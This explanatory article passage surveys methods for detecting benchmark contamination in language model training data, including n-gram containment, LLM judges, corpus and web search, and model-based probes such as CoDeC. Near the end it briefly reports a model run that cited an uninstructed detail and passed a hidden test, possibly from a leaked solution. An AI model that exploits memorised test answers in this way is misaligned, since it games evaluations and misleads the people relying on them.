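At the highest strengths of alteration, the original question can no longer be identified from some of the altered texts, so a perfect result was impossible. The results on paraphrases are better than n-gram containment could achieve with any n-gram length. But another language model was asked to write the paraphrases, and people may reword questions differently.

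Of the 1,808 benchmark questions with a match in NVIDIA's real data, 1,254 came from MMLU-Pro. A quarter of the MATH-500 problems had a match, as did about 15% of the items in IFBench (instruction following) and KernelBench (code for graphics processors). Eight of the 30 benchmarks had no matches. Of the pairs the judge checked, it rated only about 3% as severe contamination, so the first steps let through far more false matches than true ones.

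Some of the removed samples would have had a containment near 0. Several MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese, in some cases with a new final step, such as adding the numerator and denominator of the original answer. In other samples, the answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, was an intermediate step of a longer problem.

The main weakness is the shortlist, which holds at most 24 samples per question. If 100 samples contained the same translated question, a single search would leave at least 76 of them unjudged. NVIDIA processed the data in parts, which may have raised the limit. The check also covers only the problem statement, so it would miss the bare solution to the ferry problem.

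Embedding similarity flags too much when no judge reviews the matches. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a contamination check for a model specialized in computer security. In one comparison with the benchmark CM-500, exact matching and 8-grams flagged nothing, cosine similarity flagged 33.2%, and a language model confirmed only 2.2%. Questions about the same security topic tend to have similar embeddings.

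That check also ignores pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95, on the assumption that exact matching has already found them. A seven-word question with one word changed could go undetected, because it is not an exact match and is too short to contain an 8-gram.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) instructs a similar judge to treat similarity scores as "retrieval signals, not conclusions". It also lets the judge answer "uncertain", which is sensible for cases like the ferry problem with new numbers. Containment similarly serves as a retrieval signal in these pipelines, though it remains the most dependable way to find a verbatim copy inside a long text.

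### Matches that are not copies of the item

False alarms mostly come from text that the benchmark and the corpus both took from a third source. A legal benchmark might quote the First Amendment to the United States Constitution, which has 45 words, and follow it with a new 15-word question. Of the item's 53 8-grams, 38 lie inside the amendment. Its containment in almost any web corpus is therefore at least about 0.72, enough to count as contaminated under the 70% rule that Google used for PaLM. Scoring the two parts separately gives 1 for the quotation and 0 for the question, which correctly shows that only the quotation appears in the corpus.

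Wikipedia passages cause the same problem on a larger scale. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports that encyclopedic matches for BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU were most common in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages selected for their educational value. Filtering a corpus for quality can therefore raise its measured contamination without adding any benchmark questions.

Standard wording can also give a perfect score. The question "Which of the following statements is correct?" has three 5-grams, all of which occur in any large corpus, so its containment is 1 even though only the answer options identify the item. Checking the question together with the options fixes this, but as the MMLU example about credit periods showed, it can miss real copies that label the options differently.

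A judge can rule out many of these matches. NVIDIA's judge has a separate label for pairs that share only a topic or format. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) instruct theirs not to flag a page that merely contains the knowledge behind an answer. Writing such a rule still requires deciding what counts as contamination.

### Does seeing the source passage count?

Palavalli and colleagues do not count it as contamination when a model trains on test questions or passages without their answers. They call this transductive learning and expect it to raise scores much as training on other text from the same field would. They make an exception for benchmarks that have no separate answers, such as those that measure how well a model predicts a text.

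Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, treat inputs alone as contamination. Their experiment gives this some support, since adding the film reviews to the training data without labels raised the score on classifying them.

Palavalli and colleagues also tested how much training on the test data improves scores. They continued training GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, on either the test examples or an equal number of other examples from the same dataset, and then fine-tuned it. On three summarization datasets, the scores were about the same either way, so most of the improvement seems to have come from training on that type of text. Extra training on only the reference summaries, without the articles, left the model worse than no extra training. Larger models can memorize far more from a single pass over the data, so the similarity in scores may not hold for current models.

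Whether passage overlap counts as contamination probably depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. If it tests factual knowledge, an encyclopedia is a legitimate place for a model to have learned the facts. But if it tests whether a model can understand an unfamiliar passage, having trained on that passage is an advantage, even without the questions. Reporting overlap separately for passages and questions lets readers decide for themselves.

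### Corpora that outsiders cannot search

When a model's corpus is undisclosed, outsiders can search only substitutes, such as public crawls or the live web. Balepur and colleagues compared the two in February 2026, using 229 multiple-choice questions from 12 benchmarks. Annotators searched for each question on four search engines and found 123 online.

The team then tried to reproduce these labels automatically. One method ran a Google search for the question and answer and had GPT-5 judge the results. The other used infini-gram, a suffix-array search engine, to look for the exact question in several public corpora. Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa values below are from the paper, and the counts are calculated from its other scores.

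| Method | Flagged, of 123 found online | Flagged, of 106 not found | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and GPT-5 | 69 | 12 | 0.44 |
| Exact search of C4 | 120 | 97 | 0.06 |
| Exact search of DCLM-baseline | 109 | 97 | −0.03 |
| Exact search of Dolma | 75 | 60 | 0.04 |
| Exact search of Olmo 2's training data | 97 | 75 | 0.08 |

Balepur and colleagues conclude that web search with a judge is the better method, and they criticize exact matching for missing altered questions. In their experiment, however, exact search flagged 97 of the 106 questions that four search engines had failed to find, both in C4 and in DCLM-baseline. This is hard to believe, given that Xu and colleagues found no dirty HellaSwag items in DCLM-baseline. An error in the search seems more likely than verbatim copies of nearly every question, so the experiment is poor evidence against exact corpus search. Web search also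 missed 54 of the 123 questions that people had found.

The labels also record only whether a question is online, but a model can train on questions from sources that no web search covers. The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data and the Chinese MATH-500 problems in NVIDIA's samples were both in post-training data, which companies often assemble privately. A search of a public crawl could have returned 0 for these items just before the model trained on them, so a low score in a substitute corpus does not show that a model's training data is uncontaminated.

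### Tests on the model itself

Outsiders can also look for traces of a benchmark in the model's behavior. One test uses the order of the items. If the order in a published file is arbitrary, a model that has not trained on the file should assign that order no higher probability than a random shuffle. If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of 99 shuffles, which would happen by chance only once in 100 times, it has probably trained on the file. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that the test detects only contamination by whole files. It would miss a blog that quotes ten of the questions, because the blog doesn't reproduce the file's order.

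Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, present a method called CoDeC that doesn't depend on order:

1. Record the average log probability that the model assigns to the tokens of an item.
2. Put another, randomly chosen item from the same benchmark in front of it, and measure again.
3. Count the item if its log probability has fallen.
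4. Repeat this for all the items. The score is the percentage counted.

An example from a benchmark that is new to the model usually helps it predict the next item, because the example shows the format and style. If the model has memorized the benchmark, the example adds nothing and can disturb recall. The score is the percentage of items whose log probability falls when the example is added, so a fall for 870 of 1,000 items gives a score of 87%.

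Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. It distinguished datasets the models had trained on from datasets published later with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for a method that uses only the model's average prediction error. CoDeC also reacts to some copies that containment misses. For example, fine-tuning a model on altered MMLU questions raised its CoDeC score on the original questions. NVIDIA therefore uses CoDeC alongside its search of the training data.

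The high AUC may overstate how well the method detects benchmark contamination, because many of the training datasets were large parts of a corpus, such as its scientific papers. These are easier to recognize than a few hundred questions scattered over trillions of tokens. Average scores for individual datasets ranged from 0% to 60%, so a score of 50% can be normal for a varied benchmark. Even a very high score does not prove that the model saw the benchmark, because training on similar data has the same effect. The method also needs token probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

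*Excess Separability* describes a test that looks at a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. The test requires access to the model's weights and a second set of questions that differs from the benchmark only in that the model can't have seen it. Most benchmarks have no such set. The paper warns against using the test's scores to judge single items, so the test can't replace a containment figure for each question.

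Another approach compares a model's score on the published wording with its score on a paraphrase. A higher score on the published wording suggests that the model has memorized it. *CleanScore* measures this difference but reports a case where the paraphrased test had leaked and the model scored higher on the paraphrase, a difference of −0.091. A model trained on both versions could show no difference.

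The most direct evidence of contamination is a model reproducing test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a probe of four base models for items from 20 benchmarks, which counted outputs that matched only the question separately from those that also matched the answer. It also describes a run in which Kimi-K3.1-Pro cited an instruction that was not in its task and used it to choose a formula. The result passed the hidden test. The model may have seen the task's solution or made a lucky guess, and one run isn't enough to tell which. Finding no test items in a model's outputs is even less conclusive, since a model can benefit from training on a question that it never repeats.
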